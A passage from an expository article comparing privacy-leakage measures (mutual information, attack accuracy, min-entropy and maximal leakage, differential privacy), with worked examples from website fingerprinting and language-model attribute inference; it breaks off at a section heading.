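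A short calculation gives a better limit for that case. For each visit, the best guess is the most probable site. If its probability is m, no site has a higher one, so the surprise is at least log₂(1/m) whichever site is true. Averaging over visits shows that H(Y|X) is at least log₂(1/accuracy). For n equally likely sites, it follows that:

I(Y;X) ≤ log₂(n × accuracy)

If 5% is the best accuracy anyone could achieve over 100 sites, the traffic reveals at most log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Veicht and colleagues used Vladimir Kovalevsky's limit, which is sometimes slightly stricter but gives the same value here. The minimum is still 0.06 bits, so even knowing the best possible accuracy leaves the amount of information uncertain by a factor of almost 40. A published accuracy usually comes from a classifier that nobody has shown to be the best possible, in which case the 2.32-bit limit does not apply.

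### Defences that looked alike

Li, Guo and Hopper next compared defences on 94 sites, using a nearest-neighbour classifier with their own features. BuFLO sends packets of one size at fixed intervals for a set minimum time. Tamaraw refines this by padding the number of packets to a multiple of a chosen number, L. WTF-PAD fills unusual gaps in the traffic with dummy packets, and Supersequence gives groups of sites a shared traffic pattern.

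The last column of the table, calculated from their estimates, gives the lowest accuracy that the best possible guesser could have if the estimate were correct. It uses the limit above or the Hellman–Raviv bound, whichever is stricter.

| Defence | Classifier's accuracy | Estimated information (bits) | Lowest best accuracy consistent with the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BuFLO, at least 40 seconds | 9.4% | 5.57 | 51% |
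| BuFLO, at least 60 seconds | 7.4% | 4.56 | 25% |
| Tamaraw, L = 10 | 9.7% | 3.26 | 10% |
| Tamaraw, L = 30 | 8.4% | 2.81 | 7% |
| WTF-PAD | 34.0% | 6.4 | 92% |
| Supersequence, 50 clusters | 53.2% | 5.6 | 52% |

40-second BuFLO and Tamaraw with L = 10 looked equally safe when judged by accuracy, but their estimated information leakage differed by 2.31 bits. WTF-PAD looked safer than Supersequence by accuracy but appeared to leak more information. Li, Guo and Hopper concluded that testing a defence by accuracy alone is flawed.

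For Tamaraw and Supersequence, the classifier did about as well as the estimates required, so the two measures agree. For WTF-PAD and BuFLO, either much better attacks were possible or the estimates were too high. Better attacks on WTF-PAD were possible, since another group soon reached 90% accuracy and Veicht and colleagues later measured 96.7% with a neural network. WTF-PAD was a weak defence, as the information estimate had indicated, although the classifier's accuracy had made it look much stronger.

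### Replies and newer estimates

The evidence for related versions of BuFLO is less favourable to the kernel estimator. Veicht and colleagues ran a reimplementation of WeFDE on 100 sites with 500 visits each and found that its joint estimate was close to the maximum with or without a defence. This included CS-BuFLO, a variant that adapts to network congestion. An estimate near the maximum implies that some attack could recognise almost every visit, but the best of six attacks was right only 19.1% of the time, even with 4,500 visits per site. The original study reported much lower values for Tamaraw, so the software or the data may partly explain the high estimates.

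Their own method, DeepSE-WF, trains a neural network to condense each visit into a small set of numbers, then applies Ross's nearest-neighbour estimator to visits that were not used in training. It does this with and without packet timing and keeps the higher estimate, which was 2.46 bits for CS-BuFLO. If 19.1% were the best possible accuracy, the information would have to lie between 0.58 and 4.26 bits, so 2.46 is at least plausible.

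This approach tends to underestimate the information because the network condenses the data, as a test by Veicht and colleagues suggests. They merged the traffic of up to ten visits and asked which site had been selected in advance. Even an observer who could identify all ten sites would have to pick one at random, so they took the best accuracy to be 10%. At that accuracy, the information must lie between 0.21 and 3.32 bits. Their estimates for merged traffic fell within this range but close to its lower end.

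However, an observer who can identify all ten sites has narrowed 100 equally likely sites to ten, and so gains 3.32 bits. If the assumption behind the 10% holds, the true value is therefore at the upper end, and the estimates were far too low. The error is probably smaller than this suggests, because merged traffic may not let an observer identify every site and the researchers also cut long recordings short.

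Researchers still use both measures. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) credits the 2018 study with the first systematic use of mutual information for website fingerprinting. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) returned to the plug-in estimator, with 200 visits to each of 95 sites and 200 rounds of resampling. *Rate-Distortion Function for Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Defense* (2026) cites a proof that no defence can eliminate leakage if the traffic of two applications differs in certain basic ways, so it examines how far a defence can reduce leakage for a given overhead.

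Cebere, Kumar and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed recent comparison in *Understanding the Privacy-Preserving Potential of HTTP/2 Against Webpage Fingerprinting*. They studied ordinary encrypted browsing without Tor, where the observer can already see which site someone is visiting and tries to identify the page, such as a particular product on Amazon. They chose 100 pages from each of five sites and recorded 500 loads of every page under each defence. They ran five attacks against each defence and reported the best result, including how often the right page was among the attacker's top five guesses. Li, Guo and Hopper had suggested this kind of measure because it gives credit for near misses.

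Cebere and colleagues also ran WeFDE and DeepSE-WF, took the higher estimate of information, and converted the remaining uncertainty into an effective number of candidate pages, 2^H(Y|X). They warned that this number is not a bound, because both estimators may miss some leakage.

Their own attack results show that this happened. If the right page is in the top five with probability t, an extension of Fano's inequality gives:

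H(Y|X) ≤ h(t) + t · log₂ 5 + (1 − t) · log₂ 95

The last column of the table converts this limit into a number of pages. The macro-F1 is the average F-measure over all pages.

| Site and defence | Macro-F1 | Right page in top five | Estimated candidates | Most candidates the attack allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Tamaraw run by the browser | 0.24 | 51% | 38.4 | 42 |
| Amazon, Tamaraw on the image servers | 0.26 | 51% | 24.5 | 42 |
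| Amazon, hints from the main server (H2PS) | 0.41 | 73% | 29.2 | 20 |
| Amazon, padding on all servers (ALPaCA) | 0.21 | 59% | 62.2 | 33 |
| BBC, Tamaraw on all servers | 0.15 | 43% | 63.1 | 53 |

In the last three rows, the estimated uncertainty was higher than the uncertainty that remained after the attack. For padding on all of Amazon's servers, the true number of candidates was at most about half the estimate. A successful attack sets a minimum for the leakage, subject only to sampling error, so its accuracy can show that an information estimate is too low.

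Attack results can also resolve an apparent disagreement between accuracy and information. Cebere and colleagues described a mixed result for Amazon. On the image servers, attackers did better against H2PS than against Tamaraw, although H2PS seemed to leave more candidates (29.2 compared with 24.5). The attack shows that H2PS left no more than about 20. If the estimate for Tamaraw is roughly right, both measures rank Tamaraw as the stronger defence.

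## Information in the data and the skill of the attacker

Mutual information depends only on the joint distribution of X and Y, that is, how often each kind of behaviour occurs with each value of the attribute. It measures what an observer could learn if they knew this distribution perfectly and could do any calculation with it, whereas accuracy measures how well one trained model performs. A better model can therefore be more accurate on an old record even though the information in the record has not changed. In the Wikipedia study, for example, the classifier got better at recognising undergraduates and Christians among editors who had already left.

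Longer records also raise accuracy, so a higher accuracy figure alone does not show whether the attacker had more information or more skill. Chen and colleagues saw both effects when they used language models to guess gender from Facebook advertisements. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right for 59% of single browsing sessions, and for 75% of users when it had their whole history. In a separate test on 100 sessions, it was right for 60%, while GPT-5, a newer and more capable model, was right for 76% with the same advertisements.

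### A minimum from held-out log loss

Log loss connects the ideal observer to a real model. For people with behaviour x, a model's expected log loss is the true entropy, H(Y|X=x), plus D(p‖q), the penalty described earlier for stating probabilities q when the true ones are p. Averaging over all behaviour gives:

expected log loss = H(Y|X) + average D(p‖q)

The penalty is never negative, so no model can have an expected log loss below H(Y|X). Subtracting both sides from H(Y) gives:

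H(Y) − expected log loss = I(Y;X) − average D(p‖q) ≤ I(Y;X)

An analyst can estimate the left-hand side by testing the model on new people. On average, this estimate is a lower bound on the leakage. *AccretionLink* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proves the same relation for a whole history, X_1:t.

In the example of busy and quiet halves, men make up 84% of half a and 60% of half b. Suppose a model puts these shares at 80% and 65%. Its expected log loss is 0.642 bits in half a and 0.979 in half b, an average of 0.810. H(Y) is 0.855 bits, so the feature reveals at least 0.855 − 0.810 = 0.045 bits. The true value is 0.053, and the model's errors account for the difference.

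With 1,000 test members and known base rates, the standard error of this minimum is about 0.007 bits, so the analyst could typically say with 95% confidence that the feature reveals at least 0.033 bits. The plug-in estimator tends to overestimate the information, but this method errs downwards as long as nobody used the test members to train or tune the model.

The starting uncertainty must also be calculated from the base rates in the population under test. Alpay and Alpay show that any other base rates add a term that can push the result above the true mutual information. An analyst who assumed equal numbers of men and women would start from 1 bit and report 0.190 bits, more than three times the true leakage.

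Comparing two models' results needs more care, because the difference between two minimums is not a minimum. Alpay and Alpay measured how much an attacker gains by choosing which of a person's genuine posts a profiling model sees. On 52 synthetic forum profiles, with eight posts from each, choosing the posts lowered the log loss by 0.016 nats (0.023 bits), with a 95% interval of 0.009 to 0.023 nats. They caution that this reduction may not equal the change in mutual information, since the model's errors may differ between the two sets of posts. The same caution applies when testing a model before and after a privacy defence, or estimating information transfer from two classifiers.

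A minimum near zero can mean that the behaviour reveals almost nothing, or that the model predicts poorly from it, so a low minimum does not show that a record is safe. The overconfident observer who put the male share at 95% and 50% had a log loss of 0.877 bits, which gives a minimum of −0.021. This is a correct lower bound on 0.053, but a useless one.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure for observers with limited abilities. The analyst first chooses a class of predictors, V, such as all logistic regressions or all neural networks of a certain design. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in the class can achieve with X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without it. The usable information is the difference:

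I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The class V must allow its predictors to ignore X, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If V is smaller but still includes a predictor that outputs the base rates, usable information is less than or equal to mutual information.

Logistic regression gives a simple example of the gap. On the earlier website where men and women post at opposite times, the time of day and the type of day together reveal the full 0.855 bits about gender, although neither reveals anything alone. Logistic regression adds up a separate score for each feature, so it can do no better than predict the base rates for everyone, and the usable information is zero. Adding a third column that is 1 on weekday mornings and weekend evenings, when the women post, lets the same method identify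 everyone's gender and raises the usable information to 0.855 bits.

The new column is calculated from the other two, so it cannot add mutual information. It can add usable information because this class of predictors could not do that calculation. The data processing inequality assumes an observer who can already do any such calculation.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encryption. If an attacker knows the public key, a message and its encrypted version carry the same mutual information about any label, because unlimited computation could recover one from the other. But the encrypted version contains almost no usable information for ordinary text-analysis programs until someone decrypts it. Usable information, unlike mutual information, can also change when X and Y swap places, because computing the encrypted version from the message is easy and the reverse is hard.

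An image-recognition test in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* shows how large the effect can be. Logistic regression recognised 92.4% of handwritten digits from their 784 pixels, and 98.6% after a neural network had condensed each image to two numbers. It did better because the network, trained on labelled digits, had already done the difficult part of the recognition. The paper calls the condensed version "strictly more informative", which is true for logistic regression but not for an ideal observer.

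A website that publishes helpful summaries of its records, such as interest categories, may therefore expose its members more in practice than if it published the raw records, even though the summaries hold no additional information. The same distinction applies to records that accumulate. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines a conditional version of usable information, which measures what one variable adds for a limited observer who already has another. When the variable the observer already has is past behaviour, this becomes information transfer for a limited observer.

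Xu and colleagues also proved a limit on the estimation error, which depends on how flexible the class of predictors is and on the number of people, N. A simple class cannot memorise individuals, so its estimates need less data. But the limit is too loose for the small amounts of information in most behavioural features. If no predictor gives a probability below 1%, the part of the limit that doesn't depend on flexibility is 0.43 bits for 6,936 people at 95% confidence. Testing one fitted model on new people gives a much tighter minimum for the information.

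Testing against only one class of models can also overstate how well features hide a private attribute. Xu and colleagues trained features on three datasets to hide a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from one class of neural networks, and then tried to recover it with other classes. The features usually protected the attribute well against the class used in training, but the other classes extracted more information about it.

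### What language models have inferred

*Beyond Memorization*, by Robin Staab and colleagues, started a line of research on this in 2023 by testing whether language models could infer personal attributes from Reddit profiles. Later studies compared several models on similar records. Chen and colleagues gave six models the same 100 advertising sessions, chosen to match the demographics of their 891 Australian volunteers. Zaman and Garimella tested four models on 100 random cases per attribute from the filtered ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people. For each attribute, the table compares the accuracy of the least and most accurate models with the accuracy of always guessing the most common value in the full sample.

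| Records and attribute | Most common value | Least accurate model | Most accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad sessions: gender | 64% | 60% | 76% |
| Ad sessions: education | 42% | 43% | 51% |
| Ad sessions: party | 37% | 25% | 32% |
| ChatGPT histories: gender | 66% | 62% | 76% |
| ChatGPT histories: age bracket | 40% | 38% | 51% |
| ChatGPT histories: country | 43% | 68% | 83% |

Each accuracy has a standard error of about 4 or 5 percentage points, so small differences could be due to chance. But a stronger model predicted gender clearly better than the base rate, and a researcher who had tried only the weakest model would have found no sign that the records revealed it. AI companies have since released more capable models than any in the table, so even the highest figures probably understate what an attacker could do now.

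Newer or larger models are not always better at inferring attributes. GPT-4o, the oldest of the OpenAI models that Chen and colleagues tested, was the most accurate of the six at guessing age. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found that larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family, but that size predicted performance poorly across families. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, for example, did much worse than several smaller models.

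Party preference was hard to infer from advertisements. Always answering "Labor" would have scored 37%, and no model reached that from a single session. With whole histories and a prompt about Australian society, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 41.6%, about four points above always answering "Labor". Chen and colleagues describe its results as dramatically better than their two baselines, but neither baseline reflected these volunteers' politics. One always named the Liberal–National Coalition, which very few of them supported, and scored 3.1%. The other guessed at random in proportion to each party's national support and scored about 20%.

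Zaman and Garimella's full results show a wider gap between two methods of inferring attributes from the same histories. A conventional classifier using a set of measured features scored 0.52 for country and 0.64 for gender, while the language model Llama 3.3 scored 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender. These scores are F-measures averaged over each attribute's values, weighted by how common each value is.

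By the data processing inequality, the attacker's guesses also set a minimum for how much information the histories contain about each attribute. The published precision and recall imply that the guesses about country carry at least 1.2 of a possible 1.89 bits, and that the guesses about gender carry about 0.16 of a possible 0.93 bits. Some of the information about country is obvious, since writing in Portuguese points to Brazil.

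Comparing types of record is ambiguous in the same way as comparing models. For 212 of the Indian participants, the same model scored 0.83 for religion from YouTube searches and 0.71 from ChatGPT conversations. The searches may contain more information about religion, or they may contain the same information in a form that this model can use more easily.

*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* suggests that longer records can matter more than a better model. The study used 3,511 Debate.org users and about 2,000 Reddit users, with nearly equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, so guessing would give an F-measure of about 0.5. Each Reddit text combined a person's comments in one forum. On single Reddit texts, GPT-4o had an average F-measure of 0.62, compared with 0.58 for the best conventional classifier, which was trained for the task. On non-political texts alone,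 GPT-4o scored 0.61 from one text and 0.80 when the researchers combined its most confident guesses about each user.

The Reddit result probably overstates the risk for ordinary users. The researchers chose people whose comments in a partisan forum consistently won approval from its members, and such people may be easier to recognise than those with weaker views. If one party were much smaller than the other, more of the guesses for that party would also be wrong.

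### Information and attack success side by side

Few studies of language models report both mutual information and attack success. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) reports both for chains of two to five agents, each a separate language model that passes its output to the next. Each agent held a secret, and an adversary tried to infer it from the agent's output. Asif and Amiri estimated the mutual information between outputs and secrets with the neural estimator MINE and averaged it over the agents. They compared ordinary training with training that penalises this estimate.

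The table shows the results for two sizes of the Qwen model on medical questions. Each cell gives the estimated information in nats, followed by the adversary's success rate.

| Agents | Qwen-4B, ordinary | Qwen-2B, ordinary | Qwen-4B, penalised | Qwen-2B, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54; 62% | 0.61; 59% | 0.06; 18% | 0.10; 24% |
| 3 | 0.73; 68% | 0.78; 66% | 0.08; 21% | 0.14; 28% |
| 4 | 0.88; 72% | 0.94; 71% | 0.10; 25% | 0.18; 32% |
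| 5 | 1.02; 78% | 1.10; 77% | 0.13; 29% | 0.23; 36% |

Within each model, both measures rise as the chain gets longer and fall sharply with the penalty. For Qwen-4B on financial questions, Asif and Amiri report that the correlation between estimated information and the share of attacks that failed was −0.96 with ordinary training and −0.99 with the penalty. They conclude that mutual information is a reliable proxy for the risk of leakage.

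The estimated information and the adversary's success rate agree less well when different models are compared. With ordinary training on medical questions, the smaller model had more estimated information at every chain length, but the adversary succeeded one to three percentage points less often against it. Differences this small may be due to chance, but they don't support using the estimate to rank different models.

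The success rates are also hard to interpret because the tables do not give the success rate of guessing. An 18% success rate would be harmless if the most common secret made up 18% of cases, but not if it made up 1%. On the medical and financial questions, the secrets were internal details of the agents, such as representations of private prompts, rather than facts about people.

The low values after penalised training call for particular caution. MINE uses a small neural network to detect the secret, and the training changes the agents until that network detects little. A different kind of network may still be able to recover the secret, as in the experiments by Xu and colleagues. The adversary's success also fell, but Asif and Amiri describe the adversary they trained for this check as lightweight, so it may have missed the same information. A better test would be to train several larger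 adversaries from scratch on the finished agents' outputs.

### Choosing an observer

The ideal observer is the better standard for records that will remain available for years. Anyone can copy Wikipedia's edit history today and analyse it later with a newer model, and the editors cannot take the copies back. A safety assessment based only on current models could be out of date within months.

Assuming an ideal observer can also be too pessimistic. By this standard, encrypting a message with a public key protects nothing, even if no known attacker can read it. For decisions about present risk, such as which of several exposed datasets to secure first, it makes more sense to ask what available models can infer and at what cost. In the advertising study, human annotators identified gender in 74% of the 100 sessions, nearly as often as the best model. But Chen and colleagues' automated pipeline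 cost 223 times less than the annotators and worked 52 times faster. Neither mutual information nor accuracy captures these savings in money and time, which make it practical to profile far more people.

*Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* (2025) defines leakage separately for a particular adversary and for the strongest one. It considers systems that run the first part of a neural network on the user's device and send the intermediate results to a server.

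For behavioural records, the reduction in held-out log loss achieved by the best available model gives a minimum for the information they reveal about an attribute, and the analyst should state which model it was and when they ran the test. A maximum requires a different method, since even an estimate of mutual information can be too low. A publisher can guarantee a maximum by adding noise of known strength. Suppose a website publishes whether each member is in the busy or the quiet half, but randomly switches the answer for 40% of them. The published value then reveals at most 1 − h(0.4), or 0.029 bits, about any attribute to an observer who has no other information. In the example, it would reveal only about 0.002 bits about gender. If the website publishes a new value every quarter with fresh noise, the guaranteed maximum grows by 0.029 bits each time and reaches 0.29 bits after ten quarters,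 about a third of H(Y).

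## Measures for a single guess and for the worst case

Mutual information is an average, so it can be small even when a few people are fully exposed. Suppose 4.3% of a website's members belong to a religious minority, and 2% of that minority edit a page that nobody else edits. Anyone who sees a member edit the page knows that member's religion. On a website with 6,936 members, this exposes about six of them. The probabilities for everyone else barely change, so the page reveals only 0.004 bits on average, less than a tenth of what the busy and quiet halves reveal about gender.

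The problem matters in computer security, where an attacker may need only one correct guess, for example at a password. Security researchers have proposed measures of how likely the first guess is to be correct, the most that any observer could gain, and how much the most revealing single observation discloses.

### Smith's programs and the first guess

In 2009, the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith compared two short programs that handle a secret number. Aarhus University's lecture slides *Quantitative security* (2025) reproduce the argument. The secret has 8k binary digits, and all values are equally likely. The first program prints the whole secret if its last three digits are zero, and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last k + 1 digits.

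Each program's output depends only on the secret, so the information it reveals equals the entropy of the output. The first program prints 1 with probability 7/8, and spreads the other 1/8 evenly over 2^(8k−3) values, each with a surprise of 8k bits:

(7/8) · log₂(8/7) + (1/8) · 8k ≈ k + 0.169 bits

The second program reveals k + 1 bits, slightly more than the first. Yet an attacker who sees the first program's output can identify the secret with certainty one time in eight, while with the second program the chance of a correct guess is 1 in 2^(7k−1).

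Smith proposed measuring the first guess directly. The vulnerability, V, is the chance that an ideal observer's first guess is right:

V(Y) = max p(y)

V(Y|X) = Σ p(x) · max p(y|x)

Min-entropy leakage is the growth in this chance, expressed in bits:

log₂( V(Y|X) / V(Y) )

The table applies it to a 64-digit secret (k = 8) and includes a third program from Smith's paper, which always reveals all but the last three digits.

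| Program | Mutual information (bits) | Chance of a correct first guess | Min-entropy leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole secret if it ends in three zeros | 8.17 | 1 in 8 | 61 |
| Last nine digits | 9 | 1 in 36 quadrillion | 9 |
| All but the last three digits | 61 | 1 in 8 | 61 |

Min-entropy leakage distinguishes the first program from the second but not from the third. Mutual information easily distinguishes the first from the third. Smith acknowledged that these two programs pose different threats. The first usually reveals very little, whereas the third always narrows the secret to eight values.

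V(Y|X) is also the best possible accuracy, so min-entropy leakage, like accuracy, misses information that does not change the best guess. For the busy and quiet halves, V is 0.72 both before and after the observer sees the feature, so the leakage is log₂ 1 = 0. Some papers use a different formula. *Mutual Information Bounds in the Shuffle Model* averages the logarithms of the chances of a correct guess instead of taking the logarithm of their average. Its formula would give −0.02 bits here.

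Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019), in *F-BLEAU*, describe mutual information as modelling an attacker with unlimited tries and min-entropy leakage as modelling one with a single try. Smith defended the single-try model on the grounds that m tries are at most m times as likely to succeed. With a private attribute, the observer usually has no way to check a guess, and a second guess at a binary attribute is always right if the first was wrong. The single-guess model therefore suits an employer or advertiser who acts once on the most likely answer.

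### Estimating the best possible error

The error rate of the best possible guesser is called the Bayes error or Bayes risk. Smith (2011), in *Quantifying information flow using min-entropy*, notes that vulnerability is one minus this error, so anyone who can estimate the error can calculate min-entropy leakage.

Cherubin (2017), in *Bayes, not Naïve*, estimated a minimum for the Bayes error in website fingerprinting using the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new visit the label of the most similar visit in the sample. With unlimited data, this rule makes at most twice as many errors as the best possible guesser, so half its error rate is a minimum for every classifier that uses the same features. A sharper version of this limit takes the number of sites into account.

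The estimated minimum error was 6.2% without a defence, 48.6% for WTF-PAD, 56.9% for BuFLO and 69.0% for Tamaraw, so no classifier using the same features could recognise more than about 51% of visits under WTF-PAD. But the later attacks on WTF-PAD described above were right at least 90% of the time. The recordings differed, but such a large gap suggests that the older features left out much of the information in the traffic. Cherubin had stated that the minimum depends on the features, but thought it might be hard to lower much.

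F-BLEAU is a general tool for the same task that compares counting with nearest-neighbour rules. The counting method predicts the most common secret for each output, and uses the base rates for an output that was not in the sample. It therefore underestimates leakage in small samples, whereas the plug-in estimator of mutual information overestimates it. In the earlier example of 6,936 people spread over 6,859 histories, about 36% of new members would have a history that nobody in the sample had.

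Cherubin and colleagues tested the methods on simulated systems with known answers. In one with 100 secrets and 10,000 outputs, similar outputs usually came from the same secret. Counting needed 35,016 examples to come within 5% of the true error, while the nearest-neighbour rule needed 333. With more noise, both needed about 153,000, but a version of the rule that used several neighbours needed 68,058. In a contrived system where adjacent outputs always came from different secrets, counting did best.

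The "no free lunch" theorem states that, averaged over all possible distributions, every learning rule does equally well on outputs missing from its sample, so no method is best for every distribution. Cherubin and colleagues therefore recommend running several estimators and choosing the one whose estimate converges fastest.

### Observers with other aims

A first guess treats all correct answers as equally valuable, but an advertiser may care more about finding women than about finding men. A gain function, g(w,y), states how much the observer gains from action w when the true value is y. The observer chooses the action with the highest expected gain, so the two vulnerabilities become:

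V_g(Y) = max_w Σ p(y) · g(w,y)

V_g(Y|X) = Σ_x p(x) · max_w Σ_y p(y|x) · g(w,y)

The g-leakage is log₂( V_g(Y|X) / V_g(Y) ). *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) treats min-entropy leakage as the special case in which the gain is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose the advertiser gains 1 for each woman correctly identified and ½ for each man. Without the feature, the best policy is to answer "man" every time, for an average gain of 0.36. With it, the best policy is to answer "man" in half a, for an average of 0.42, and "woman" in half b, for an average of 0.40. The overall average rises to 0.41, so the g-leakage is 0.19 bits. If all correct answers were worth the same, the feature would not help, because "man" would be the best guess in both halves.

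A publisher rarely knows what observers want. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, therefore defined maximal leakage as the largest growth in the chance of a correct guess about anything connected to the behaviour only through Y. This seems to require checking infinitely many possible targets, but they proved that the answer has a simple form:

maximal leakage = log₂ Σ_x max_y p(x|y)

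Men are more likely than women to be in half a, with probability 0.583, and women are more likely than men to be in half b, with probability 0.714. These two probabilities add up to 1.298, so the maximal leakage is log₂ 1.298 = 0.376 bits.

The proof works by splitting the common values of Y into rarer ones. For example, the observer might have to name one of four groups: women, or men born in one of three parts of the year. Women and the two larger groups of men each make up 28% of members, and the last group makes up 16%. Without the feature, the best guess is right 28% of the time. With it, the observer names one of the larger groups of men in half a and women in half b, and is right 36.3% of the time, which is 1.298 times as often. The men's birthdays are unrelated to their editing, and splitting the men by birthday only keeps "man" from being the best guess in both halves.

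Maximal leakage remains the same if the observer chooses what to guess after seeing the behaviour, makes several guesses, or is scored with any non-negative gain function. It depends on which values are possible but not on how common they are, so these habits would give 0.376 bits on a website with any mix of men and women. But a limit calculated for gender does not apply to religion if religion affects editing separately.

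Mutual information never exceeds maximal leakage, but it can be much smaller. If a website publishes the answer to a yes-or-no question, where both answers are equally likely, but reverses it 49% of the time, the mutual information is 0.0003 bits and the maximal leakage is 0.029 bits, about 100 times as much. *Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks* (2025) describes a family of intermediate measures with a parameter α. The measure equals mutual information when α is 1 and approaches maximal leakage as α grows without limit.

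### What one observation reveals

Maximal leakage still averages over observations. It is 0.029 bits for the page that only members of the minority edit, because so few people edit that page. Issa and colleagues accepted this, as their model allows a revealing event if it is rare enough. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) warns that rare, revealing outputs can make averaged measures severely underestimate the risk.

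Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, removed the average. Pointwise maximal leakage has a separate value for each observation x:

ℓ(x) = log₂ max_y ( p(y|x) / p(y) )

For the busy and quiet halves, the measure equals the largest gain in the earlier person-by-person table, which is 0.222 bits for half a and 0.515 bits for half b. For an edit to the revealing page, it is log₂(1/0.043), or 4.54 bits. Like maximal leakage, the measure applies to any non-negative gain function. *Information Leakage Envelopes* (2026) points out that this covers both attribute inference and attempts to discover whether someone is in a dataset.

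Saeidian and colleagues illustrate the difference with a secret that has three equally likely values. One system outputs the true value two thirds of the time and each of the others one sixth of the time. In the other system, value 1 always gives output 1, value 2 gives output 1 or 2 with equal probability, and value 3 gives output 2 or 3 with equal probability. Both systems have a maximal leakage of 1 bit, but output 3 of the second system reveals the secret with certainty. Maximal leakage and mutual information are both averages, but mutual information includes every change in probability, and here it is 0.33 bits for the first system and 0.79 bits for the second.

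A publisher can limit ℓ(x) for every observation, or allow exceptions with a total probability of at most δ. Edits to the revealing page have a probability of 0.00086, so a δ of 0.001 would leave the six members unprotected. Allowing exceptions also means that processed data can break a limit that the original data met. If someone mixed the revealing observations with an equal number of ordinary ones, the mixture would reveal less per observation, about 3.6 bits, but its probability would be above 0.001, too high to count as an exception. Saeidian and colleagues proposed a stricter version that holds after any processing.

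Small samples distort pointwise leakage even more than they distort averages. If 28% of people are women and one woman has a unique history, the estimate for that history is log₂(1/0.28), or 1.84 bits, even when behaviour is unrelated to gender. The evidence is much stronger when six editors of one page all belong to a 4.3% minority, since this would happen by chance less than once in 100 million cases. Maximal leakage is also hard to estimate. Issa and colleagues proved that estimating it requires a known lower limit on the probability of the attribute's rarest value, and that the necessary sample grows as this limit falls.

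### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, as noted earlier, is a guarantee that holds for every population. In the local version, each person's record passes through a random process before anyone else sees it. For any output z and any two possible records, x and x′:

p(z|x) ≤ e^ε · p(z|x′)

On the website that switches each member's published half 40% of the time, a busy member appears as busy with probability 0.6 and a quiet one with probability 0.4. The ratio is 1.5, so ε is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. One published value can therefore change the odds of any attribute by a factor of at most 1.5. If 28% of members are women, the probability that a particular member is a woman cannot rise above 37%. With the habits in the example, it rises only to 30%.

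Saeidian and colleagues connected the measures. If a method satisfies local differential privacy with parameter ε, and the rarest value of the attribute has probability p_min, then:

ℓ(x) ≤ log₂( 1 / (p_min + e^(−ε) · (1 − p_min)) )

This gives 0.40 bits for the example. Mutual information cannot exceed the average of ℓ(x), so the same limit applies to it. Issa and colleagues showed that local differential privacy corresponds to the largest growth in guessing success over all observations and all populations. *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions* (2026) accordingly presents pointwise maximal leakage as a generalisation of local differential privacy.

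Differential privacy's ε covers every population, which can make it too strict. Suppose that an attribute has 1,000 equally likely values, that behaviour also has 1,000 possible values, and that people with the first value of the attribute never show the first behaviour but otherwise behave at random like everyone else. No observation reveals more than 0.0015 bits, but ε is infinite because one combination is impossible. A public list of everyone's attributes also has an infinite ε. Exact records such as Wikipedia's edit counts have no finite ε either, because they contain no noise, so differential privacy cannot rank them by how much they reveal.

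The guarantee also has a limit when people's data are related. Suppose a website publishes a noisy count of its Muslim members, and one person's answer changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most e^0.1, or 1.11. If ten relatives share a religion and an observer knows this, the factor for the family can be as high as e^1, or 2.72. Whether this inference violates anyone's privacy is the same question disputed in the case of Mr. S. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Maximal Per-Record Leakage and Leakage-Distortion Functions for Privacy Mechanisms*, object that differential privacy assumes records are independent, which is often unrealistic. They assume instead that the observer is uncertain about the whole dataset by at least b bits, and calculate the largest mutual information between the output and any one record over all beliefs that meet this condition.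 Their measure averages over outputs, as Shannon's does, but takes the worst case over those beliefs.

The two approaches can also work together. In the shuffle model, each person adds noise to their own answer and a trusted party then mixes the answers. *Mutual Information Bounds in the Shuffle Model* proves that an observer who knows everyone else's original answer learns at most roughly (e^ε − 1)/(2n) nats about the remaining person's, where n is the number of people. For 6,936 people and the 40% noise, this limit is about 0.00005 bits, apart from a correction that shrinks faster than the limit as n grows.

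### Which question each measure answers

The table gives the results for the busy and quiet halves and for the page that only members of the minority edit. For differential privacy, the attribute is the input and the behaviour is the output.

| Measure | Question | Halves (bits) | Revealing page (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | How much does average uncertainty fall? | 0.053 | 0.004 |
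| Min-entropy leakage | How much does the chance of a correct first guess grow? | 0 | 0.001 |
| g-leakage | How much does a particular observer's expected gain grow? | 0 to 0.376 | 0 to 0.029 |
| Maximal leakage | How much could any observer's expected gain grow? | 0.376 | 0.029 |
| Pointwise maximal leakage | How much could it grow after this observation? | 0.222 or 0.515 | 0.001 or 4.54 |
| Local differential privacy | How far could the odds shift in any population? | 1.03 | No limit |

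### The case for Shannon's measures

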